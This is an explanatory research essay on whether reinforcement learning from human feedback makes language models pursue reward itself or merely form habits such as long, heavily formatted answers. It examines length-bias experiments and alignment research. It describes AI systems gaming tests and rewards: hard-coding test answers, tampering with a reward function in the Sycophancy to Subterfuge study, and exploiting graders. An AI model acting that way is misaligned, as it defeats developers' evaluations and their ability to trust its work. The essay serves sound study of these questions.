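Since 2023, a note on the essay has limited its argument to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in step where the agent predicts the results of its actions and picks the best. Some critics conclude that the argument applies only to a narrow class of agents. A reader started a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, after seeing the writer gwern argue that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. One respondent replied that the essay's argument fails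 even for the methods named in the note, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that has learned to track reward by itself.

The answer illustrates this with two levers, of which only the left gives a reward at first. A simple network with no inputs, trained with REINFORCE, learns to pull left every time. If training then stops and the rewards switch, it keeps pulling left forever, as Turner's account predicts. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can adapt if it receives its past rewards as input and has trained through such switches. After a switch, it might pull the wrong lever five times without reward, then move to the other lever with no further training. The answer describes such a network as having learned an internal algorithm that targets reward.

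Language models resemble the recurrent network in that they read everything earlier in the conversation and can adjust to it, but for length and formatting, RLHF looks more like the simple network's situation. The recurrent network learned to follow reward because it could see its rewards and because the rewarded lever sometimes changed. In ordinary RLHF, the policy does not see its scores, and the reward model usually stays fixed for long stretches of training. If long answers score higher throughout, the policy gets no practice at adjusting when they stop scoring higher.

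That could change with other kinds of training. According to the same answer, if the input indicated which lever was being rewarded, the network would learn to use that information and would switch without a single failed attempt. Some training prompts do contain this kind of information, such as a grading rubric or a visible set of tests. A policy trained on enough of them might learn to look for what the grader rewards and act on it, including when its old habits would have earned less reward.

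Best-of-N selection does optimize for reward, as another contributor to the discussion argues, because it searches sampled answers for the one with the highest score. But this search takes place outside the policy. If a developer samples 16 answers and shows the user the longest because it scored best, its length is not evidence of what the policy was pursuing. Turner likewise suspects that the key factor is how much of a system's computation goes into search while it is running.

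### The argument Turner withdrew

Turner has given up one part of his 2022 argument. He had reasoned that reward could become an agent's main goal only if the agent began to pursue it early, before other goals took hold, and that the agent would not yet know reward existed. He asked why a trash-collecting robot early in training would ever think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then pick it up". If the robot worked in a room with blue walls, he wrote, one might as well expect it to think about making the walls blue. People, similarly, come to love their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system.

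However, pretraining exposes a language model to text about reward and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, so in the example with two weights, s may be above zero from the first step. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analyzed what pretraining would change. In 2025 he added to the essay that RLHF "may well reinforce such thoughts", though he thinks only empirical evidence can settle the matter.

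The withdrawal weakens the case considerably. The comparison with evolution and the red-object argument show that high reward does not guarantee an agent that pursues reward, but only the withdrawn argument gave a reason to think such an agent unlikely. Without it, the habit view depends on score-directed computations being weak or rare when a chat model writes an ordinary answer, and nobody can infer that from the training algorithm.

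Training on many kinds of task could make even a weak score-directed computation matter. Turner considered this in 2022. When an agent trains on mazes and sonnets, its maze skills are reinforced only in mazes, but any thinking about reward could be reinforced in both. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of task, with a separate habit for each. If a score-directed computation were active on all of them at a tenth of a habit's strength, its weight would grow 100 times as much as the weight on any one habit. Even at a tenth of the activity, it would then contribute ten times as much to each answer. This calculation leaves out how gains shrink as an answer becomes nearly certain, but it shows how a weak tendency could come to dominate.

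Turner answered that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities. A more specific answer for verbosity is that writing at length is itself a general habit that can earn reward on questions about history, cooking and the sky. Broad training would therefore reinforce it as much as it would reinforce the pursuit of scores. Broad training favors score-seeking most when the behaviors rewarded on different tasks have nothing in common except the score.

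### Specification gaming and reward optimization

By 2025, coding models were exploiting flawed tests often enough that people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He replied that December with an essay on the TurnTrout site, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He traces the confusion to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, which used "reward hacking" for two things. One is specification gaming, as when a model writes the expected results of each test directly into its code. The other is reward optimization, in which the model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Such a model might overwrite the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or search for the text that most strongly activates its reward model.

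Turner considers the observed cases to be almost purely specification gaming. Verbosity fits that description because twenty words of repetition are an unintended way to raise a score. But classifying it this way doesn't establish the policy's motive, as Turner acknowledges. His term "reward optimization" also covers choosing an ordinary action because it maximizes reward, and he wrote that there was no experimental data on this kind. Højmark and colleagues have since begun to measure something close to it by changing what models believe about their graders.

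Even when a model tampers with something, the line between reward tampering and specification gaming can be unclear. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a program run faster, and the model alters the timer so that it reports zero seconds. The same edit is reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, but specification gaming if the timer is only an instrument that the reward function reads, like a camera.

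Turner's evidence on tampering comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study that tried to lead Claude gradually toward modifying its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was obviously broken. He takes this as support for his prediction that trained models do not care to tamper with their reward.

A rate that low makes it hard to believe that a high reward was Claude's main goal in those trials. The training may still have had an effect, though. If Claude would never have edited the reward function without the earlier steps, then those steps produced the eight cases, and that small tendency could grow with more training. The result also has little bearing on prose style. A model that was unwilling to edit its reward function, or didn't think of doing so, could still pad its answers because it expected padding to score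 well.

Written reasoning might seem to offer more direct evidence, since a model sometimes writes something like "to get higher reward, I should do X". Turner lists four ways to read such a sentence:

- The model may be using "reward" loosely, to mean doing well.
- It may be repeating a pattern from its training text, in which AI systems reason about reward.
- It may want reward because reward helps it reach another goal.
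- It may value reward for its own sake, which is the possibility his 2022 essay argued against.

If a chat model reasoned "a detailed answer will score better here" and then wrote six paragraphs, all four readings would be possible. On the first reading, the model may only be trying to answer well. On the second, its reasoning may have had little influence on what it wrote. To deal with belief transfer, Højmark and colleagues told the model that its scorer and its readers have opposite preferences. Doing the same here would help distinguish the first reading from the last two.

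### Two predictions

Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts. He also thinks models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. Finally, it looks easy to him to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has set out what would prove him wrong.

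His first prediction fails if a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication describes a system that meets three conditions. The system must behave like a reward optimizer, as the 2022 essay defined one, in over 70% of cases across varied tasks. The behavior must come from standard reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximize reward and no training on examples of doing so. The system must also try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward, and not just find an unintended way to complete the task.

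The second prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one also fails and there is evidence that the model was not acting out a stereotype. Researchers could provide that evidence by reproducing the result in a model whose training text contained nothing about AI, by showing that the behavior persists after stereotypes about badly behaved AI are removed, or by credibly tracing the behavior to reinforcement learning alone.

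These conditions are demanding, and the first prediction is a poor guide to verbosity because it requires the model to influence the reward signal itself. A chat model might pad every answer because it wants high reward-model scores, drop the padding as soon as it learns that the reward model has changed, and never tamper with a file. It would value scores in the sense that matters for style. But it would probably not count against Turner's predictions, because padding looks like specification gaming under his criteria, so both predictions could hold even if such a model were in everyday use.

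## The case that the habits point to an internalized target

Researchers who think a policy may come to aim for high scores can still accept Turner's account of the algorithm. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith cites Turner and agrees that a model need not adopt reward as its goal just because reinforcement learning shaped it. The two sides disagree about what training is likely to produce in a model that already knows what a reward model is.

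### Who expects policies to aim at scores

Carlsmith's candidate is the "reward-on-the-episode seeker". An episode is roughly the period whose consequences training pressures a model to consider. For a chat model in ordinary RLHF, that is usually the one answer the reward model is scoring. The seeker wants a high score for that answer and doesn't care about the scores of later ones.

He finds it "natural to privilege" this hypothesis, for two reasons. A model that understands its situation and aims at reward will get a lot of it. Training can also remove many rival goals. If a model were acting out of curiosity, developers could put it in situations where curiosity earns little reward, and training would then weaken the motive. He adds that the structure of training does not settle the question. His analysis also assumes that the model makes and carries out plans, which he admits is not an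 innocuous assumption. A chat model may plan very little when it explains the color of the sky.

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris treat reward-seekers as one kind of "fitness-seeker", a model that pursues its own influence over how the deployed model behaves, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. Redwood Research considers other kinds about as plausible, including a model that will give up reward to get developers to deploy it. Long answers could help a model get either reward or deployment, so they cannot show which one it is pursuing.

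Like gwern, the cognitive neuroscientist Seth Herd thinks Turner's argument covers too few systems. In his answer to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Herd says Turner is right about some systems but probably wrong about any future general AI trained by reinforcement learning. An agent that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest predicted reward is aiming at reward, and does so more accurately as its predictions improve. Herd is much less sure about chat models. He thinks RLHF might give a chat model a general representation of whatever earns reward, but he expects this to happen only long after developers have given such systems explicit goals.

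A policy could also aim at the scores of one particular reward model. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that aims to score well under whatever process will actually evaluate it from one that aims to score well under a specific process, such as the one its developers used in 2023, even after they replace it. The second kind would have internalized a target, but like a policy with a length habit, it would keep writing long answers after reading that the new reward model scores short ones higher. Carlsmith thinks this kind is less likely because training under a new process would work against it, but that pressure is weak while developers keep the same reward model, as they often do in RLHF. Evidence that a policy ignores information about its scorer therefore doesn't quite rule out an internalized target.

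### Concepts the model already has

One argument for score-seeking builds on Turner's concession that a model may have thoughts about reward from pretraining, before it receives any. Pretraining text includes explanations of reward models, including complaints that they favor long answers. If the model uses this knowledge even slightly in answers that score well, RLHF will strengthen that tendency, and after enough updates the policy may routinely use its representation of the reward model.

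Carlsmith argues that advanced models of every kind will need to represent concepts like reward, honesty and human values in detail, so they can differ in complexity only in how they direct their motivation at one of those concepts. His argument suggests that a policy could come to pursue scores with little added complexity, because it would already have the concept of a score.

This removes an obstacle to score-seeking, but also to other motives. The model also has concepts of a thorough explanation, a satisfied reader and a well-organized article, and those are probably more active than the concept of a reward model when someone asks why the sky is blue. A model can also know what reward models are without knowing that one is about to score this answer. Carlsmith gives the deliberately silly example of a model that values reward but thinks it is a giraffe. Højmark and colleagues note that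 models may represent graders, reward and oversight in different ways, so the relevant concept may not be "reward model" at all.

The argument is strongest for length, because people have written so much about reward models' preference for longer responses that a policy's belief about it is likely to be correct. The argument is weaker for emoji, because scorers differ in how they rate them.

Both views predict a confident tone. Carlsmith borrows an example from Piper in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could cheerfully say yes, or it could give a long, uncertain account of whether it has wants at all and which of them would help anyone. A rater would plausibly prefer the cheerful reply, so a policy that aimed at ratings would give it even if the uncertain one were truer. But Carlsmith points out that training would also penalize the uncertain reply in a policy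 that didn't aim at ratings.

### One motive or many habits

Bold text, bullet points, extra paragraphs and confident wording have no obvious connection, except that reward models tend to score them highly. If they are separate habits, training had to build each one, whereas a single motive to pursue high scores would explain them all.

Redwood Research gives several reasons why training might favor a single goal that applies everywhere. A widely applicable pattern gets reinforced in more situations than a narrow one. Regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions during training, may also favor a single goal, and so may a more general tendency of networks toward simple solutions. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that one general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than many specialized ones.

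The saving is smaller than it looks, however. A policy that pursues scores can't write in the favored style unless it also believes that bold text and lists score well and that expressing doubt scores badly. It therefore needs one motive plus about as many beliefs as the other policy has habits. Someone defending the economy argument could reply that pretraining already supplies these beliefs, which is fair for well-known biases like length. But for the undocumented quirks of a particular reward model, training would have to teach the beliefs one at a time, much as it would have to teach the habits.

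Finding many rewarded habits together is also only weak evidence for a single motive, because reinforcement predicts each of them too. Suppose a reward model favors five features, and each has an independent 90% chance of appearing in the policy's answers if training builds habits, or a 95% chance if the policy pursues scores. All five then appear together 59% of the time if training builds habits and 77% of the time if the policy pursues scores. Someone who considered the two explanations equally likely before seeing all five features should raise the probability of score-seeking from 50% to about 57%. The percentages are invented, but the shift stays small as long as both explanations predict every feature well.

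The habits could also share a cause that has nothing to do with scores. Length, headings, lists and a confident tone all make an answer look thorough and professional, so a tendency to write that way would produce most of them. Mallen and Shlegeris raise a related possibility about code. When a model that is trying to please its developers loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer to a faulty test, training may change its belief about what they want without changing its aim of pleasing them. Similarly, a chat model might come to believe, falsely, that readers like long, heavily formatted answers, and that one belief would explain several style habits.

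Mallen and Shlegeris note that training may also favor habits for their speed, since drives tailored to one context take less computation than reasoning about reward. They add that even a policy that pursues scores could rely on such shortcuts most of the time. It would then write its usual long answer without considering the scorer, and depart from the habit only when it noticed that the habit would score badly.

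### What varied training favors

Mallen and Shlegeris give another reason to doubt that a policy will remain a collection of habits. Each new kind of training task presents a situation for which the policy has no habit. If the policy knows what would score well there and acts on that knowledge, training will strengthen its motive for doing so. They compare this with pretraining, in which a language model learns both particular passages and general patterns of language, and training reinforces the general patterns more because they help with more texts.

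*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, turns this intuition into a small mathematical model. The model sorts every attempt at a task into one of two types, according to whether it involves reasoning about how to get reward. The average reward on a task is then

p × S + (1 − p) × L,

where p is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, S is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the rest. The post calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill.

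All three quantities change during training. Both skills can reach the same maximum, and each improves faster the more often the policy uses it. Getting better at one task can also make the policy better at similar tasks, and reasoning about reward on one task makes the policy more likely to do so on others. But getting better at tasks without thinking about reward does not improve S, and vice versa.

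Suppose there is only one task, p is 0.01, S is 0.6 and L is 0.4, and training adjusts the log-odds of each in proportion to how much this would raise the average reward. The push on p is then p(1 − p)(S − L), or about 0.002. The push on L is (1 − p) × L(1 − L), or about 0.24, which is 120 times as strong. The local skill therefore catches up with S before p has risen much, and after that, training no longer raises p.

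Suppose the policy trains on many tasks, and that the tendency to reason about reward carries over fully between tasks while local skills don't carry over at all. Every task then pushes on the same p, but each local skill gets a push from only one task. With 120 tasks, the two pushes start out equal. If p starts at 0.001, equality takes about 1,200 tasks. Reasoning about reward needs more than an equal start to dominate, but in the post's simulations, too, the rarer such reasoning is at first, the more tasks training must include before it dominates. The relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern held in simulations with up to 10,000 tasks that could differ from one another, provided that reasoning about reward helped on average and carried over at least as well as local skills did.

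These results come from equations, and the post describes some of the assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It proposes an experiment on real language models in which researchers would first train a model to reason about reward at a chosen rate, then reinforce it on one task or on many. They would check whether reasoning about reward can take over from a lower starting rate when the tasks are more varied. A reader commented that the equations leave out how much training it takes to acquire a skill. If reasoning about reward only works on top of local skill, training may be more effective when it improves the local skill instead. The reader also noted that a skill such as arithmetic can be general without concerning reward.

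Writing at length also applies across many tasks. If that habit carries over as fully as reasoning about reward does, adding tasks multiplies both pushes by the same number. In the example above, the ratio stays at 120 to 1 in the habit's favor, however many kinds of prompt there are. Bold text and bullet points should carry over almost as easily.

Reasoning about reward must also lead to higher-scoring answers than not reasoning about it. If a policy's reasoning wrongly assumed that hedging raises the reward model's score, answers based on that assumption would score worse, S would be lower than L, and training would lower p. More prompts of the same kind would strengthen this effect.

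Mallen and Shlegeris concede that training may involve too few kinds of incentive to favor a general motive. Developers might use only a fixed reward model, some test cases and a few other reward functions, and a separate simple motive for each of these could earn nearly all the available reward. They mention a model studied at Anthropic that is motivated to exploit flawed tests when it writes code but behaves well in conversation.

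A variety of graders would matter more for style if the graders disagreed about it. Suppose one reward model favors long answers, a rubric for customer support favors short ones, and a third grader deducts points for lists. No single length habit would work for all three, and a policy could score higher by recognizing which grader it faces. It could still get by with separate habits if each grader came with a recognizable kind of prompt. Separate habits would be much harder to sustain with hundreds of graders and prompts that describe what each one rewards.

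### Finding exploits by thinking about the grader

Turner argued that a policy may never stumble on reward-seeking, because training can reinforce only the answers the policy samples. The same fact can support the opposite conclusion, because thinking about the grader changes what a policy samples. A coding model that considers how the tests work may notice that they check only three inputs and write a program that handles just those three. Random variation would rarely produce such a program. When the program passes, the update strengthens both the trick and the reasoning that led to it.

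The toy model captures part of this effect by letting S improve faster than L. On a single task, reasoning about reward can start with no advantage and still win if it improves quickly enough. A commenter on the post suggested that such reasoning might improve quickly because it leads a model to try effective strategies. The commenter also thought it quite plausible that narrower drives would do better, because they would make the best strategy for their own context easier to notice.

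How much this matters depends on how often the rewarded behavior appears in ordinary sampling. Suppose the policy thinks about its grader in one attempt out of 1,000, and an obscure exploit turns up once in 100 of those attempts but only once in a million ordinary ones. About 91% of the discoveries will then come from attempts that involve thinking about the grader, and training will strengthen that thinking along with the exploit. Suppose instead that the rewarded behavior is an extra paragraph, which appears in a third of ordinary answers and in two thirds of those that involve thinking about the grader. Only about 0.2% of the answers with the extra paragraph will have involved that thinking.

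The exploration argument is very weak for length and only slightly stronger for bold text or leaving out "I think", which ordinary sampling also finds easily. It would be stronger for a style that ordinary sampling hardly ever produces, such as a code block in a recipe, if that style appeared suddenly and the reward model turned out to favor it.

The solution a model ends up with can also depend on the strategies it explores first, a "rich-get-richer" dynamic that the research group Geodesic describes in *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*. Writing long answers is among the easiest strategies to find. Once a model has learned to do this, thinking about the scorer can add only the reward that the habit doesn't already earn.

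Mallen and Shlegeris also wrote in 2025 that many models probably finish training without attempting some exploits that would have earned more reward. If those models had been reasoning about their graders regularly and well, they should have found more of these exploits. This doesn't rule out occasional reasoning about graders, and models that know their graders better may do more of it.

### How much weight the habits carry

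Few people who take score-seeking seriously claim that long answers are evidence of it. Redwood Research considers it "far from certain" that fitness-seekers will arise, and it excludes fixed behavioral patterns from the category even when developers didn't intend them. For example, it classifies a model that hard-codes the answers to faulty tests as reward hacking, not fitness-seeking. A habit of using bullet points would also be excluded. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) likewise lists saying sycophantic things to the user among the substitutes for reward that a model might pursue for their own sake. It treats collections of such substitutes, which could easily include length and formatting, as one of three prominent possibilities, alongside fitness-seeking and the pursuit of influence as a means to long-term power.

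These writers mostly see signs of score-seeking in things other than verbosity and style. *Physics of RL* cites written reasoning about reward that emerged in a model without deliberate training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) judges that current models' misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles an effort to perform well in training and evaluations. Højmark and colleagues measured growing sensitivity to graders over training, but on coding tasks.

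On this view, verbosity is weak evidence of score-seeking, and its weight depends on the model. Long answers barely favor score-seeking in a small model that knows almost nothing about reward models and was trained against only one. They are somewhat stronger evidence in a model that can describe its own training accurately and was trained against many graders with conflicting criteria, because such a model is more likely to have had a useful concept of the scorer when it wrote them. Even then, most of the reason to suspect score-seeking comes from what the model knows and how it was trained, and would be nearly as strong if its answers were short.

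## Whether fitting the scorer is enough to produce the habits

A language model can learn to write long answers from a reward that depends only on token count. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Long Way to Go*, while investigating why RLHF makes answers longer. Their models were small and reward models have improved since, but the experiment is a good starting point because the policy has no complicated scorer to learn about.

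### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that could already follow instructions and trained them with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, with preferences from human labelers. Stack contains answers from Stack Exchange's technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in each pair, using one prompt that encouraged a helpful reply and another that encouraged an unhelpful one.

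The researchers first trained policies against ordinary reward models, one for each of three datasets. Answers got longer on all three, and scores rose. To find out how much of the rise in scores came from length, they sorted the answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average score within each bin before and after training.

Suppose that before training, 80 of 100 answers fall in a short bin with an average score of 0, and 20 fall in a long bin with an average of 1. After training, 20 are short and average 0.05, while 80 are long and average 1.05. The overall average rises from 0.20 to 0.85, a gain of 0.65, but the gain within each bin is only 0.05. About 8% of the improvement is therefore independent of length, and the rest comes from writing more long answers.

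The table gives the results, along with win rates. A win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a panel of simulated judges (prompted OpenAI models) preferred an answer to the starting model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, before and after training on the learned reward | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of score gain independent of length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
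| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of 8 answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is not robust. Answers there more than doubled in length, so only a few length bins contained many answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which held the average answer to 120 tokens, the share independent of length was 15%. Stack answers were already close to the length limit before training, so there was less to gain from making them longer. The method also counts any useful content that comes with extra length as a length effect.

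For the length-only policies, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

On WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length earned 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens earned 0.5. The resulting policies won about as often as those trained against learned reward models. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the length target gave answers that averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of the other policy's.

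Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may be biased toward long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the WebGPT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also produced longer answers that won less often. The researchers suspect that the penalty steered the policy away from padding by repetition, which is improbable under the starting model, and toward more descriptive answers. If so, the reward only pushed the policy toward longer answers, and the model's existing knowledge of how people write determined what the extra words were.

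A formula that rewards only length reproduced the verbosity and most of the apparent improvement. Because it rewards nothing else, the result doesn't require the policy to know what reward models score highly. The policy could still, in principle, pursue even this simple score for its own sake.

The researchers also tried to stop training against learned reward models from lengthening answers. They subtracted a penalty for length in one experiment and excluded long answers from the updates in another. On two of the three datasets, each measure stopped the reward from rising at all. A policy seeking high scores by any means might have found another way to raise its reward. But this is weak evidence against score-seeking, because a 7-billion-parameter model may have been unable to find another way even if it was seeking high scores.

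Changing the scorer's preferences worked better. On Stack, the researchers removed pairs until longer answers lost as often as they won, then trained a new reward model on the remaining data. The policy trained against it wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model's 203, and beat the ordinary RLHF policy in 57% of comparisons. They also trained a harmlessness reward model that tended to score shorter answers higher, and the policy trained against it didn't write longer answers. In these experiments, answer length followed the scorer's preferences, which would happen whether training had produced a habit or a motive.

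### Newer reward models

Later work has confirmed that policies exploit length, but the effect is probably smaller with current reward models. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score among eight answers to the same prompt, and found averages of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Lamparth and colleagues tested newer reward models and found that the same kind of correlation was at most 0.13, though on different prompts and answers. The 2% figure comes from one dataset and one reward model from 2023, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for a chat model trained today.

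Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, confirmed that removing length from the score removes much of the policy's tendency to write long answers. They gave a reward model two outputs, trained one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and used only the second to train the policy. This kept answers from growing without a separate length penalty. An automated judge also rated the answers higher than answers of the same length from policies trained against an ordinary reward model.

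Lamparth and colleagues' experiment with a length penalty produced the newer finding that looks most like score-seeking. Their policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, lost 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Its answers got shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The changes under the penalty could be read as the policy looking for another way to a high score after longer answers were penalized.

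A shift of this kind can happen without any search. Suppose 60% of a policy's long answers express doubt, but only 20% of its short answers do. If 70% of its answers are long, 48% of its answers express doubt. If a length penalty reduces the share of long answers to 20%, the share expressing doubt falls to 28%, even if the reward for confidence doesn't change. If the reward model also slightly favors confidence, the update will make confident answers even more likely. Lamparth and colleagues describe the effect as a redirection of optimization pressure. This is a claim about training and does not establish what the policy computes.

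### The best policy under a KL penalty

One can calculate what a policy that fits its scorer perfectly will write, without assuming anything about how it works. For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes answer y, π_ref(y) the probability that the starting model writes it, and r(y) its score. RLHF tries to maximize

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

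The first sum is the average score, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model. In this notation, the earlier formula for the ideal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this expression for r(y) into J makes the terms with π_ref cancel, and leaves

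J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y)).

The remaining sum is the KL divergence of π from π*. It is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. Z doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when π = π*.

Suppose the starting model writes a long answer 20% of the time and a short one 80% of the time, the long answer scores one point higher, and β = 0.5. The starting odds of a long answer are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The formula multiplies these odds by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The new odds are about 1.85, which is a probability of about 65%.

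If the short answer scores 0 and the long answer scores 1, J is 0.41 for this policy, 0.20 for a policy that keeps writing the long answer 20% of the time, and just under 0.20 for one that always writes it. The last policy has the highest average score, but the penalty for moving so far from the starting model cancels the whole benefit.

A policy that wanted only high scores, and knew that long answers score better, would probably write them every time. A rate of 65% looks more like a tendency that training has strengthened by some amount. But this isn't a reliable test, because the KL penalty acts on probabilities and would also push the score-seeking policy toward 65%. If the penalty's weight β were small, both kinds of policy would almost always write long answers.

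Someone who saw only the answers could accurately describe any policy with these probabilities as maximizing the score minus the penalty. This is true even of a policy that stores only a table of answers and how often to give each one.

### Selecting answers with the weights unchanged

Best-of-N selection is a useful control because it makes a system's answers longer without changing the language model. Suppose again that a model writes the long answer 20% of the time and the reward model always scores it higher. The selected answer is short only if all N samples are short, so its chance of being long is 1 − 0.8^N. That is 67% with five samples and 97% with sixteen. The five-sample figure is about the same as for the trained policy in the last example.

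Singhal and colleagues came close to a real example when they selected the longest of eight answers. This raised the average length from 100 tokens to 141 on WebGPT, from 203 to 249 on Stack and from 59 to 117 on RLCD. Selecting with a reward model that only partly tracks length would have raised the averages less.

This control matters mainly for systems that use selection. Most chat models send the user a single sampled answer, so if that answer is long, the tendency is in the policy. Best-of-N selection shows only that choosing among ordinary answers by score can produce the pattern in the text.

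### Verbosity without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does change the policy's weights, but it involves no reward model and gives no answer a score. It starts from the expression for r(y) in the derivation above and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the reward. The term β log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out. If labelers preferred A to B, the loss is

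−log σ(β log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B) / π_ref(B))).

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that A wins is 50%. With β = 0.5, an update that doubles the probability of A and halves that of B raises the predicted chance to 67% and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.41. The policy learns directly from stored pairs of answers, and nothing evaluates the answers it would write itself.

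DPO lengthens answers anyway. When Singhal and colleagues tried it on their three datasets, the average answer length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack, and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the effect more closely in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using the public Anthropic dialogues and a set of Reddit post summaries. The preferred dialogue answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. They were longer still with a smaller β, which lets the model move further from its starting point.

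A policy can therefore turn a slight bias in its training data into a strong habit without a scorer. Pythia 2.8B was learning from fixed pairs of answers when its own answers grew longer, though the growth might look like the work of a model that had identified what its judges like and was overdoing it. Most of the growth came early, with answers almost doubling in length within the first tenth of one pass through the dialogue data. GPT-4 judged that their quality peaked at about the same point and did not improve afterward.

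Park and colleagues also trained policies with an extra term in the loss that compensates for differences in length. On the dialogues, this policy improved steadily through two passes and ended up better than the ordinary one, with answers about half as long. They suggest that ordinary DPO learns length quickly but fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

Park and colleagues explain the growth in length using an implicit reward, defined as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)). On answers from the dataset, this quantity had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained policy wrote, length explained between 30% and 46% of its variation. They conclude that the policy exploits errors in its implicit reward on unfamiliar text, much as an RLHF policy exploits a reward model.

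The implicit reward measures how much more probable training has made an answer, calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so saying that the policy writes answers with a high implicit reward comes close to saying that it writes what it has become more likely to write. *IR³* (2026), which proposes another way of reconstructing rewards, makes the related criticism that DPO's reward is tightly coupled to the policy's own log-probabilities. Some of the correlation with length may also be arithmetic. The implicit reward is a sum over an answer's tokens, and in text sampled from the trained policy, each token adds a positive amount on average. If the average is 0.1, an answer of 50 tokens totals 5 and one of 100 tokens totals 10, even if the policy has no particular preference for length.

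The training algorithm may also contribute to verbosity. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers a proof that DPO's optimization is sensitive to length, and a modified version that shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while performing better. If part of a DPO model's verbosity comes from how the loss handles long sequences, that part isn't evidence that anyone prefers long answers, let alone that the model has an interest in satisfying such a preference.

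Verbosity can arise under DPO, where there are no scores to obtain, but this doesn't rule out score-seeking. If a computation that represents evaluators as preferring detailed answers helped to make the preferred answers more probable, DPO would strengthen it, just as a policy gradient would.

### Reading a reward off a policy

Auditors can also use the expression that DPO relies on to work backward from a trained policy to a reward. Suppose they see that a model has gone from writing long answers 20% of the time to 65%. The log-odds of a long answer have risen by 2.0. If the auditors know that β was 0.5, they can multiply the two and correctly conclude that the long answer scored one point higher.

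If they don't know β, they can recover the relative advantages of different answers to the same prompt, but not the size of the advantage, which would be two points with β = 1 and a fifth of a point with β = 0.1. They also can't recover the average score for a prompt, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the best policy unchanged.

The calculation works equally well on a model that has never received a score. Suppose developers train the same starting model to imitate encyclopedia articles, and it also writes long answers 65% of the time. With β = 0.5, the calculation gives the same one-point reward for length. Any policy that gives some probability to the same answers as its starting model is the best policy for some reward, so we can't tell from the existence of that reward whether the policy pursues it.

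Real auditors can't list every possible answer, so they estimate a reward function from samples. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behavior. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied it to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that they had trained to write less toxic text. They then fitted a new reward function, a single linear layer on top of a language model's internal representation, to score nontoxic text above toxic text.

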